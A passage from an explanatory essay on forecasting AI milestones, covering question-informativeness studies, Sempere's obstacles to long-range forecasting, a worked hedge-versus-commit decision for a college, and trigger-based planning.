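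Among questions about events by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting websites. McCaslin and colleagues consider this result preliminary. With so few participants, one person's strong opinion could dominate an average, and the quick first ranking poorly predicted the later one. The ratings also measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually will. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast extinction and four of the indicators, but the series doesn't close until July 2100.

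Dai and colleagues tested whether AI models could do the experts' part of this work more cheaply. They had eight models each propose one question for each of 293 Polymarket events, then measured how much the market price moved when the answer came. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the most informative moment in hindsight. Even so, giving other models the answers to Opus 4.6's questions improved their average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176, and newer models may do better.

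The wording of a question can matter as much as its subject. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one model generated a question about whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another generated a question about whether they would arrest and charge one. The first question scored 0.135 bits because the arrests moved the market's estimate of whether the jewels would be returned. The second scored 0.002 bits because traders had already adjusted by the time the charges came four days later.

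### Sempere's obstacles

Sempere, who forecasts with the Samotsvety group, gives several reasons why good forecasters may still do badly on long-term questions about AI. The most basic is slow feedback. An election forecaster learns from many results a year, while someone predicting the order of two milestones in the 2030s may wait a decade for one result.

Forecasters may also learn habits from short-term questions that fail over longer periods. Expecting slower change than most people do works well over six months but could work badly over 20 years. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. In every year without one, a forecaster who always says 0% gets a better score than a forecaster who correctly says 2%. The one who says 0% has an 82% chance of still being ahead after ten years. Choosing the forecasters with the best records could therefore favour people who ignore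 rare events.

Some of the most important questions can't be scored in time to help. If the question is whether AI will permanently take power from humanity, a "yes" comes too late for anyone to use. Warnings can also be self-defeating, as in the earlier power-cut example.

Sempere also suspects that forecasters aren't considering the true account of AI's future. He points out that most observers failed to foresee the rise of large language models. Updating can't raise the probability of a sequence that nobody has listed. A forecaster can reserve some probability for "something else", but she has to guess how likely any piece of evidence would be in that case.

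He suggests three approaches. People could give more weight to long-term forecasts from forecasters with good short-term records, which he calls a "Faustian bargain" because the skill may not carry over. They could also write out rival hypotheses and track the evidence for each, or fund forecasting that starts from particular decisions. Despite the obstacles, he thinks forecasting compares reasonably well with alternatives such as deferring to prominent thinkers. That seems right for order in particular, since a vague story about what comes next has the same weaknesses, and they are harder to see because the story can't be scored.

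### Choosing a plan

The principal has to act before anyone knows the order. If she moves most places from programming to plumbing, the college gains $10 million if A comes first and loses $10 million if B does. If she hedges by keeping both courses, it gains $5 million either way. With probability *p* that A comes first, committing to A has an expected value, in millions of dollars, of:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

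This is more than 5 only when *p* is above 75%. The probabilities calculated earlier for the three paces lead to different choices:

| Pace | Chance that A comes first | Expected gain from committing | Gain from hedging | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 92% | $8.4m | $5m | Commit |
| Twice as fast | 76% | $5.2m | $5m | Commit, narrowly |
| Four times as fast | 64% | $2.8m | $5m | Hedge |

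Faster progress makes the hedge more attractive here, even though A is still more likely to win. If the principal considers the three paces equally likely, committing is worth about $5.5 million. If she could learn the pace before choosing, she would commit in the first two cases and hedge in the third, for an average of $6.2 million. Waiting to learn the pace is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about $0.7 million.

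The calculation gives a dollar lost the same weight as a dollar gained. If a $10 million loss would close the college, the principal may reasonably hedge even at 92%.

The principal may also distrust the probabilities, since a few points either way would change the middle row. Planners who use robust decision-making look for a plan that does acceptably in many possible futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one. They test each plan against a large set of simulated futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and revise it to handle them. The hedge does well by this standard. If she hedges, the most she can miss out on is $5 million, when A comes first. If she commits and B comes first, she is $15 million worse off than if she had hedged.

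Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach for governments, with strategies that can serve different goals, adapt to surprises and withstand shocks. They compare AGI with a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is.

Hedging costs money. At 92%, the college gives up an average of $3.4 million by keeping both courses, and a government that hedges against every scenario would spend a great deal preparing for things that never happen. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* warns that trying to prepare for all possible scenarios can make it too hard to act. It cites a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write several scenarios and then forecast clusters of near-term questions that show early which scenario is emerging. The government can then put more money into preparing for that one.

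### Waiting for a trigger

Forecasters can also limit the harm from a wrong forecast by deciding in advance how to respond to particular events. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering any plan that assumes slow progress once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or once AI largely automates more than half of AI research. They would match each response to the relevant evidence, so that new AI abilities prompt safety measures and changes in the labour market prompt help for workers.

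*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports other signs to watch for, drawn from interviews. The researchers most often mentioned coding ability, including the length of tasks an AI system can complete. One suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Two pointed to AI companies keeping their best models for internal use, which outsiders might not see until much later.

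A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose the college will start retraining plumbers for other work as soon as an AI system runs a large software project alone, and the retraining takes a year. At today's pace of progress, there is a 76% chance of finishing before robots can do the plumbing. Assuming that delays to the milestones don't shrink, the chance falls to 50% if progress is twice as fast and 36% if it is four times as fast.

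An earlier trigger gives more time but causes more false alarms. In the updating example, month-long research projects were twice as likely under the first sequence as under the second. A government that used them as its trigger would still act wrongly 30% of the time when the second sequence was true, and fail to act 40% of the time when the first was true.
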